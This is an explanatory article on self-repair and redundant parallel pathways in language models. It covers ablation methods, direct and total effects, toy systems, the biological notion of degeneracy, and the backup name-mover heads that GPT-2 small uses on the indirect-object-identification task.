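# Redundant parallel pathways and self-repair inside language models

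## How a transformer adds up its answer, and what removing a part measures

Self-repair occurs when an experimenter disables one part of a trained language model and later parts change their output in a way that makes up some of the loss. Researchers have also found that an intact model often reaches an answer by several routes at once, called parallel pathways. Both findings come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. In the best-known case, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They disabled the three attention heads that supply the answer to a simple name-completion task, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

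A result like that has two broad possible explanations. The model may run one algorithm and have spare parts for some of its steps. Or it may have no single algorithm, only many overlapping rules of thumb (heuristics), each of which favours the right answer on some inputs. Their outputs would add up, so removing one would have little effect. A description of a single algorithm should also cover inputs that nobody has tested, whereas a description of a few heuristics among many holds only where those few dominate.

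Removal experiments are the main evidence on this question, and they are easy to misread. What they measure depends on how a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, builds its output.

### From text to scores

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of a running total at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of transformers on this running total, called the residual stream, and most later work does the same. Each component of the network computes something from the total so far and adds the result back in, which researchers describe as "reading from" and "writing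 to" the stream. Because writing is always addition, a component can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative.

Two kinds of component do the work, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas for both. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and its output is

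$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. The weights settle where the head looks, and the matrix settles what it copies from there. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" at the last position can carry that name to the place where the model needs it.

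A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a number from the stream and multiplies its own fixed vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors, so a neuron is a component in the same sense as a head, only smaller. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

With $z^l$ for the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ for the summed output of that layer's heads and $m^l$ for the output of its MLP layer, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the whole update as

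$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

Applying this from the first layer to the last, $L$, gives

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right),$$

where $z^0$ is the vector for the token itself. The final stream is a plain sum of everything that every component wrote.

Two steps remain. A normalisation divides the final stream by a measure of its own size, $\sigma$, and rescales each entry by a learned factor (collected in a matrix $G$). In many recent models $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first. Then an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

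$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z^L)} \left( z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right) \right) G\, W_U.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single raw logit means little. Researchers either subtract the average logit or report a logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Wang and colleagues reported an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their name task. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

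The last equation is linear except for $\sigma$, which depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy is to fix $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run. We can then multiply out the bracket to get a separate contribution from each component, a method called direct logit attribution. Each contribution is the number of logits the component adds to or subtracts from a given token's score, and the contributions sum to that score.

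Holding $\sigma$ fixed is an approximation, and not always a close one. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested it on GPT-2 small by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the fixed-$\sigma$ figures differed from the recomputed ones by an average of 49% of the typical effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, the error fell to zero, which follows from the algebra. Direct contributions are therefore a good guide to which heads matter, but their exact values are less reliable.

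The architecture makes every transformer add up its answer this way, whatever it computes, so the sum is not evidence for the many-heuristics reading. The terms also depend on each other, since a late head computes its output from what earlier components wrote. A strict step-by-step procedure and a set of independent rules would both appear as a list of numbers that add up to the logit. To tell them apart, researchers have to change some terms and see how the others change.

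### Three ways to remove a component

Removing a component, or ablating it, means replacing its output while the model runs, without changing the weights. The three common replacements remove different things.

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. A head may write roughly the same vector on every input, and later components may have come to depend on that constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with the input-specific information, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, a stripped-down model has to keep more of its components to perform well, probably because zeroing even an irrelevant head can push relevant ones into states that never occurred in training.

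Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that one name appears twice. All of their original prompts repeat a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, and only within the same sentence template, to preserve the grammatical information.

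Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. Because the component really produced this vector, it has a normal size and shape, but it carries information about the wrong input. If the other prompt was about Alice, a name-copying head now copies "Alice". McGrath and colleagues averaged each ablation over 15 alternative prompts because results from single replacements varied a great deal.

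Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by feeding later components a false or incoherent signal. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the damage under this best constant was 33% of the damage under mean ablation for the median component, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zeroing, and the rest is spoofing. Most components of GPT-2 small have little to do with the task, so the proportions may well differ for the few heads that matter. Still, an ablation score clearly reflects the effects of the replacement as well as what the component contributed.

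Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact at issue, such as a true statement and a false twin, and record a component's activation on both. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the twin's activation minus the original's, a replacement value $v$ amounts to a dose of

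$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the model unchanged, a dose of 0 means that the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and a dose of −1 gives the component its value from the opposite prompt. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which greatly exaggerates the signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, though not for each pair, and the dose from resampling depends on the other prompt. Two studies can therefore "remove" the same component and cause quite different changes in the rest of the model.

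### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Once a component's output has been replaced, there are two ways to record the consequence. The first is to hold every other component at the output it had in the ordinary run. The logit then changes only by what the component itself had been writing towards the answer. This is its direct effect. If $a$ is the original output and $\tilde{a}$ the replacement, the change in direct effect is

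$$\Delta \text{DE} = \left[\frac{\tilde{a} - a}{\sigma(z^L)}\, G\, W_U\right]_{\text{answer}}.$$

Only components at the last token position have a direct effect on the next-token prediction. Components at earlier positions can affect it only through attention heads in later layers.

The second way is to let every later component recompute its output from the altered stream. The resulting change in the logit is the total effect, which an ordinary ablation experiment measures. It includes the direct effect plus the effect of any changes in later components.

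Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Resample ablation brings its contribution to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but it falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes later in the model compensate for 60% of the loss.

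Because the logit is a sum, self-repair equals the total change in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus the effect of the final normalisation dividing by a different $\sigma$. Suppose that in the example a later head goes from adding 0.1 to adding 0.3, and a later MLP layer goes from subtracting 0.3 to subtracting 0.2. Together these changes account for the 0.3 of self-repair. The formula counts both as repair, but only the later head has taken over some of the first head's work. The MLP layer had been partly cancelling the first head's output, a pattern called erasure, and it now subtracts less because there is less to cancel.

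In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the repair on the name task into its sources. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, they zeroed the ten heads that contribute most to retrieving the name and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Increased contributions from other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of that. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally push against the answer and now pushed less, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation. The 0.51 may also include some reduced opposition, because it is a net figure. Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, they stored the weights of ten name-retrieving heads at very low precision, using deliberately crude rounding. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

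Self-repair can also exceed the original loss, in which case the model does better without the component, or it can be negative. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair "downstream breakage" when the ablated component had been helping. In that case the later components also do worse, so the total effect is larger than the direct effect.

Ablating a useful component often has a total effect smaller than the component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, and Rushing and Nanda found it for many single heads in several model families. McGrath and colleagues had expected breakage, with a total effect at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution to the answer and also corrupts the input of every later component that relied on it, and both should hurt.

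Ranking components by how much their removal hurts performance can't distinguish a head whose loss the model fully compensates for from a head that does nothing. Ranking by direct effect can instead overrate components. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer transformer in which later components remove what earlier ones wrote, so an early component can get credit for a contribution that never reaches the output.

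## Four simple systems that survive the loss of a part

Several unrelated reasons can explain why a model keeps its answer after losing a component. They are easier to tell apart in toy systems small enough to work out by hand. Each of the four systems below has rough counterparts in real models. In each one, a few parts output numbers that add up to a logit difference, and the system answers correctly as long as the total is above zero. Removing a part means setting its output to zero.

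- In the standby system, A writes 2, and B writes 2 only if A is silent.
- In the vote system, A and B write 1 each.
- In the released-opposition system, A writes 3 and D writes 1. C reads A's output and writes minus half of it, which brings the total to 2.5.
- In the bottleneck system, five detectors write 0.4 each into a mediator, an internal variable through which their influence must pass to reach the output. The mediator writes 2 if it receives at least 1, and otherwise writes nothing.

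The table gives the result of each removal, with self-repair again equal to the change in the total minus the change in direct effect.

| System (intact total) | Part removed | Change in direct effect | Change in total | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby (2) | A | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | A and B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Vote (2) | A or B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| | A and B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
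| Released opposition (2.5) | A | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| | C | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| | A and C | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| | A and D | −4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottleneck (2) | one or two detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | three detectors | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| | mediator | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An experimenter who removed one part of the standby system at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. The self-repair figure reveals A but not B, because B writes nothing until A is gone. To find B, the experimenter has to check how the other parts respond when A is removed, or remove both A and B.

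B also needs some way to detect that A has stopped. Engineers who build standby systems face the same problem. NASA describes computers, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's self-test-and-repair machine, whose spares stay unpowered until the system detects a permanent fault. In the toy system, B starts when A goes silent, so the result depends on the ablation method. Zeroing A activates B, but resampling leaves A active, so B never starts and the answer may be lost.

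The vote system survives without any self-repair. B writes 1 whether or not A is there, and the answer stays correct only because the total had some margin. Removing one part halves the logit difference but doesn't change accuracy, so the apparent damage depends on the measure. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one falls from 88% to 73% when one part is removed, and to 50% when both are.

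Released opposition is erasure without a backup. A contributed 3, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.5, because C stops subtracting 1.5. If the experimenter removes A and holds C at its old output, the total is −0.5 and the answer is wrong.

Two checks distinguish this system from standby. First, the later part's contribution rises from negative to zero here, but from zero to positive in the standby system. Second, once A is gone, removing B lowers the total by another 2, but removing C does not lower it further. A real component can do both. If a head's contribution goes from −1 to +0.5 when an earlier head is removed, two thirds of the change is released opposition and one third is new support.

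In the bottleneck system, the detectors write only to the mediator, so they have no direct effect on the answer and direct logit attribution would miss them. Removing one detector leaves the mediator with an input of 1.6, removing two leaves 1.2, and removing three leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold. Removing any pair therefore doesn't change the output, but removing a third detector eliminates it entirely. Recording the mediator's input as well as the final output would show the margin shrinking from the first removal. The detectors are highly redundant but the mediator has no spare, so studying only one of these stages would mislead a researcher about the system as a whole.

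### The same rule twice, or two rules that agree

These figures don't depend on which rules the parts follow. Suppose a vote system has to choose between "is" and "are". In one version, A and B both find the subject and write 1 for the verb that agrees with it. In another, A does this but B uses the nearest noun instead. After "The keys", both rules favour "are", so the vote rows of the table describe both versions exactly.

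After "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. The version with one rule still scores 2 for "are". In the version with two rules, A adds 1 and B subtracts 1, so the total is 0. Removing B improves the answer, and removing A makes it wrong. Removal experiments can therefore distinguish the two versions, but only on prompts where the rules disagree. To write such prompts, the experimenter needs some idea of what the rules might be.

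The first version runs a single algorithm twice, and the second uses a pair of heuristics. On ordinary prompts, both still work after the same parts are removed, and by the same margins, so robustness to removal is not evidence for either version.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, use "redundancy" for several structurally identical parts that serve the same function, and "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can perform the same or similar functions. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives a twin-engine boat as an example of redundancy and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy. Either the sails or the oars can move the boat in a breeze, but only the oars work in a calm.

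Edelman and Gally argued in a 2001 review that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. Degenerate parts usually overlap only partially. *Networked buffering* compares this overlap to a transport fleet in which the vehicles can replace one another only for certain tasks. The genetic code is a standard example of degeneracy, since several different three-letter codons specify the same amino acid. Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel showed in 2013 that environmental stress can "lift" this degeneracy in bacteria, so that normally equivalent codons lead to different amounts of protein.

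Gene knockouts are the closest biological counterpart to ablation. A geneticist disables one gene and sees how the organism fares. If the organism has a second copy of the gene and does well, redundancy is the obvious explanation. But losing some genes that are not redundant also has little or no effect on fitness, as Kocaoglu and Alexander note, citing Wagner's 2000 work on yeast. Other genes with different structures may compensate for the missing one, or the organism may not have needed that gene under the conditions of the experiment, and we can't tell which from the organism's health alone.

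The biological definitions don't transfer directly to language models. No two attention heads have the same weights, so under a strictly structural definition all the spare capacity in a model would count as degenerate. But two heads with different weights can still follow the same rule, so it is more useful to compare what they compute. Research on language models mostly uses "redundancy" for any case where several parts can do the same job.

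Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of degeneracy in 1999 that looks only at effects on the output. In the form that Kocaoglu and Alexander use, it is

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ \left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O) \right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\, MI^P(X;O) \right],$$

where $X$ is a network of $n$ elements and $O$ is its output. The experimenter injects random noise into a subset $X_j^k$ of $k$ elements and measures the mutual information $MI^P$, which is the number of bits that the subset and the output share. The angle brackets average this over subsets of size $k$. The second term is what a subset would share with the output if every element had its own separate portion of the influence. A positive remainder means that the elements' influences overlap.

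Two switches can control the same staircase light, so that flipping either one turns it on or off. Noise in one switch shares 1 bit of information with the light, and so does noise in both together. The formula gives $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ for $k = 1$ and 0 for $k = 2$, so the degeneracy is 0.5. If each switch has its own lamp, one switch shares 1 bit with the output and both share 2, so the degeneracy is 0. The staircase switches get a positive score although they are identical, so a positive score shows that the parts' influence overlaps, but not that the parts differ.

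Kocaoglu and Alexander ran into two problems that would be worse in a language model. The first appeared when they simulated networks of ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections raised measured degeneracy, apparently because an isolated node with constant output looks the same as a very robust one. After they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell with cutting, as it should. The second problem is size, and they concluded that the exact calculation is unfeasible for networks of even moderate size. A network of 100 such nodes has $2^{100}$ possible states, far too many to sample, and GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, whose outputs are not binary.

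### Three computers and a vote

Engineers have a pure case of one algorithm that runs several times. In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same calculation and a voting circuit passes on the majority result. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much this helps. If each module works with probability $R_M$, and the voter never fails, the system works when all three modules do or when exactly one fails:

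$$R = R_M^3 + 3R_M^2(1 - R_M) = 3R_M^2 - 2R_M^3.$$

With majority voting, three modules that are each 90% reliable make a system that is 97.2% reliable. Voting doesn't improve reliability if each module is 50% reliable, and it reduces reliability below that, so three modules at 40% make a system that is about 35% reliable. According to NASA's *Triple Modular Redundancy (TMR) Computer Operation Improved* (1967), a failed module stays active, so if a second one fails in the same function, the faulty modules can outvote the good one.

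Like the system with five detectors, this design can have a bottleneck. With a single voter, it survives the failure of any one module but not of the voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore triplicated the voters as well. They also found that voting more often improves reliability. They calculated that dividing a computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise its chance of completing its task from 37% to 95%, assuming perfect voters.

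This arithmetic assumes that the modules fail independently, which is reasonable when a part burns out at random but a poor assumption when the fault lies in a rule that all the modules share. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Both shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine ignition sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes both shutdowns to an internal value related to horizontal velocity, which had grown too large for the 16-bit integer that the software tried to store it in. The standby unit failed first, the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later, and the rocket broke up.

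The same software had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, because the value couldn't get so large on that rocket's trajectory. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The flight computer could switch to the standby unit if the active one failed, so the system would probably have tolerated the loss of one unit in a test on an Ariane 4 trajectory. That test would not have exposed the flaw that both units shared. A standby unit with different software might have survived, but it would sometimes have disagreed with the active unit when nothing was wrong.

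### Telling one rule from several

Researchers can't look up whether two components of a language model work the same way, but four kinds of observation help them infer it.

- Joint removal shows which parts cover for each other. If two removals are each harmless but together lose the answer, each part was probably covering for the other. Neuroscientists see a similar pattern in brain damage, where two lesions can cause a larger deficit than the sum of their separate effects, and *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) explains it by degeneracy. On its own, though, the pattern fits identical parts equally well. It becomes informative when the experimenter compares kinds of input. With two different rules, it takes both removals to lose "The keys", but on "The keys to the cabinet" removing the subject-finding part is enough to produce the wrong verb.
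- Unusual inputs separate rules that agree on familiar ones. If two parts start to favour different answers, they are almost certainly following different rules. Continued agreement is weaker evidence, because the test may not have included the inputs that would separate them.
- Correlated errors point towards a shared rule, as with the two Ariane units. Some inputs are hard for almost any rule, however, so it means more if two parts give the same wrong answer than if both merely fail.
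- Shared intermediate variables are the most direct sign of a common procedure. If A and B both read one internal record of whether the subject is plural, then changing that record should switch both of them from "are" to "is". A part that goes by the nearest noun should not respond.

We can infer little from a shared variable about the steps before it. The five detectors in the bottleneck system could follow five different rules, each reliable on a different range of inputs, and still feed one mediator that every later step depends on. A model built like this would use many heuristics to recognise a situation and a single procedure to act on it.

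## Removing attention heads: the backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of backup components in a language model comes from GPT-2 small's name-completion task, which researchers still use to test new methods. Wang and colleagues found the backups while identifying which attention heads perform the task. The undamaged model also has parallel routes, which researchers have studied less than the backups.

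### The task and its 26 heads

The task is indirect object identification. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" introduces two names and then repeats the subject's name, John. The correct completion is the recipient's name, Mary. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, in which either name could come first. GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the recipient's name than to the subject's on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

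A three-step procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that the model implements this procedure with 26 of its 144 heads. They found these heads with a method they call path patching. Path patching replaces what one head sends to one chosen destination with what it would have sent if the prompt had contained three unrelated names. The other heads' outputs stay fixed, so the change in the logit difference measures the effect of that one connection. They first looked for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on back to the early layers.

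The 26 heads fall into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the subject's name onto the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second mention, attend to the word after the first and write the same position |
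| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the recipient and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and write against them |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

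The name movers copy almost any name they attend to. Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at individual names through each name mover's copying matrix, and the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The answer therefore depends on where the name movers attend, and the S-inhibition heads largely control that. The negative heads pass the same test with the sign reversed, a behaviour that later researchers named copy suppression.

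### Parallel routes in the undamaged model

Information about where the subject first appeared reaches the S-inhibition heads by two routes. In one, a duplicate-token head at the second "John" attends directly to the first "John". In the other, the induction route, a previous-token head first records at "went" that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" then uses that record to attend to "went".

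To check what the two groups pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the position information in the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Both groups therefore pass on mainly the position of the repeated name, with little information about which name it is. They get the position in different ways, which biologists call degeneracy.

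Neither route can fully replace the other, though. When Wang and colleagues ran the 26 heads with all other heads knocked out, the logit difference was at least 2.6. Knocking out the four induction heads as well reduced it to 0.97, and knocking out the three duplicate-token heads instead reduced it to 0.60. If either route were enough on its own, removing the other would have lowered the logit difference much less. In the full model, heads outside the 26 might have helped.

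A second pair of signals runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. A token signal identifies the name to avoid ("John"), and a position signal identifies the place to avoid (where "John" first appeared). On an ordinary prompt they rule out the same name. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the order of the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal alone, and putting in random names does away with the token signal but keeps the position signal. The resulting logit differences were:

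| Token signal | Position signal original | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results quite well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The average error is 7% of the ordinary logit difference. When the signals conflict, position wins, and the model prefers "John" if the position signal says to avoid "Mary".

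This is close to a vote between two different rules, as the many-heuristics reading predicts. But both rules affect the name movers' attention, and after that the model follows a single procedure, copying the name that receives the most attention.

The cues may also vary with the sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by sentence structure. When the recipient's name comes second, as in "John and Mary went", four heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair, and name mover 9.9 attends to it because of that mark. This cue doesn't depend on repetition, so the three-step procedure leaves it out.

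### Removing the name movers

Each class had several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some name movers. To check, they knocked out all three known name movers at once and repeated the search. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and a different set of heads now wrote the answer. They kept the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and did not already belong to another class. They called these heads backup name movers.

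Before the removal, the eight backup heads behave differently. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) look like weaker name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, so they have little effect on the logit difference. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject and favours the wrong name. Head 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention, and published descriptions disagree on whether it copies that name or suppresses it.

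In the 26-head circuit without its name movers, the logit difference was 2.11. Wang and colleagues then removed six of the backup heads one after another, and it fell to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and finally 0.81. The largest drop, from 1.37 to 0.95, came from removing 11.2, which had favoured the wrong name in the intact model. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but the result shows that a head's ordinary behaviour can be a poor guide to what it does when other heads are missing. Removing either of the last two backups, 9.0 or 11.9, lowered the logit difference by just 0.04, and only in a test that had also removed the name movers and the negative heads.

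The backups are also only part of the explanation for the small loss. Wang and colleagues noticed that the negative heads pushed less hard against the answer once the name movers were gone, and that 10.7 even began to support it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, added up the direct contributions of each group before and after the removal:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
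|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had supplied 2.52. The eight backup heads replaced 1.11 of this and the other heads 1.17, so the backups account for slightly less than half of the compensation. The other heads' share includes the weaker opposition from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which is the same effect as the released opposition in the toy systems.

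Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured the same groups independently and also found that opposition matters more than backup. With mean ablation, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, and removing the name movers lowered it by 0.30. If the two effects were independent, removing both groups would raise it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. With the name movers gone, the negative heads had little left to oppose. The gap between the expected and measured effects was about 1.8, compared with about 1.1 for the name movers and backups. Erramilli also tried to predict the effect of removing arbitrary mixtures of these heads. Adding up the groups' separate effects gave an average error of 0.386. Allowing for the backups reduced this only to 0.377, while allowing for the negative heads reduced it to 0.259. Ahmad and colleagues go further and interpret the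 backups themselves as counterweights that are already active before any heads are removed.

Gong and colleagues' loss of 0.28 out of 2.57 is 11%, about twice the original 5%. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and mean ablation, whereas Gong and colleagues used one template and zero ablation. The choice of prompts clearly affects the starting logit difference, which was 2.57 rather than 3.56 before anyone removed a head. It also affects the loss. Using mean ablation throughout, Erramilli found a loss of 0.46 on one template and an average loss of 0.30 over eight variants. Zero ablation is not necessarily harsher than mean ablation here, as Erramilli's figures imply that zeroing the name movers improved the result by about 0.12. The 5% is therefore an average over one set of prompts with one kind of ablation, but in all these versions the loss is small compared with what the name movers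 contribute.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Backup heads make it harder to show that a circuit explains a behaviour. The usual test is to knock out everything outside the circuit and see whether it still produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call a circuit that passes this test faithful. Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, making it 87% faithful. They left the MLP layers in place, and the heads depend on these layers. When the researchers knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

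A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either one works, like an OR gate. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will see it perform as well as the whole model. To expose the omission, the researcher has to remove $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has no components left, but the model still answers correctly through $C_2$.

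Wang and colleagues turned this into a second criterion, completeness. Write $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $K$ for any set of components in the circuit. The incompleteness for that set is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where the backslash means "without". A complete circuit keeps this small for every $K$, so that it behaves like the model under damage as well as when intact.

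The third criterion, minimality, requires that the explanation include no unnecessary heads. Each head must make a difference once some set of other heads is removed. In the OR example, each part of $C_1$ matters only once $C_2$ is removed, so both chains belong in the explanation. All 26 heads passed, though some barely did, with effects of about 1% of the logit difference.

Completeness was harder to test because there are too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the full model. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's preference for the right name. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The damaged circuit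 and the damaged model differ only in the heads outside the 26, so some of those heads must become important when certain combinations of the 26 are missing. Wang and colleagues could not say which heads these were or what they did.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was better than the 26-head version by the first criterion. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them was enough to show that it was incomplete. Matching the intact model closely is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model can use.

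The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's answers with GPT-2 small's on each prompt. With mean ablation, the 26 heads agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. On the model's other errors, the circuit gave the right answer, so it couldn't explain them. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads to restore. On new prompts, adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

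These omitted heads act in the undamaged model, so they are not backups. In one case they changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Such influences are hard to see in average scores because GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong. The 26 heads account well for how the model usually reaches its answer, but other parts of the model occasionally determine the result.

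### Sentences that separate two rules

Picking the name that is not the subject of the last clause gives the same answer as the three-step procedure on every original prompt, because the subject of that clause is always the repeated name. The two rules give different results if the prompt also repeats the recipient's name, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The clause rule still gives Mary, but the three-step procedure discards both names and has nothing left to output.

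Wang and colleagues wrote prompts of this kind, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the middle sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The model's behaviour lies between what two simple strategies would produce. It should have been close to guessing if it only counted repetitions, and the second mention of the indirect object should have made little difference if it simply followed the grammar of the last clause.

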